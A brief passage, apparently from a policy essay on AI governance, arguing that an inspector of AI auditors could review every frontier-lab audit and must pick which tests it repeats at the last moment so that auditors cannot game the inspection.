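The PCAOB can read only a small sample of audits, but there are so few frontier developers that an inspector of AI auditors could review every important audit each year. If it caught concealment in half of the audits it reviewed, as in the earlier example, the chance of exposure would rise from 5% to about 52%. An auditor would then gain nothing from a leaked list of audits due for inspection, but it could still gain from knowing which tests the inspector planned to repeat. The inspector would therefore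 have to choose those tests at the last moment and keep its staff from taking jobs with the auditors for some time after they leave.
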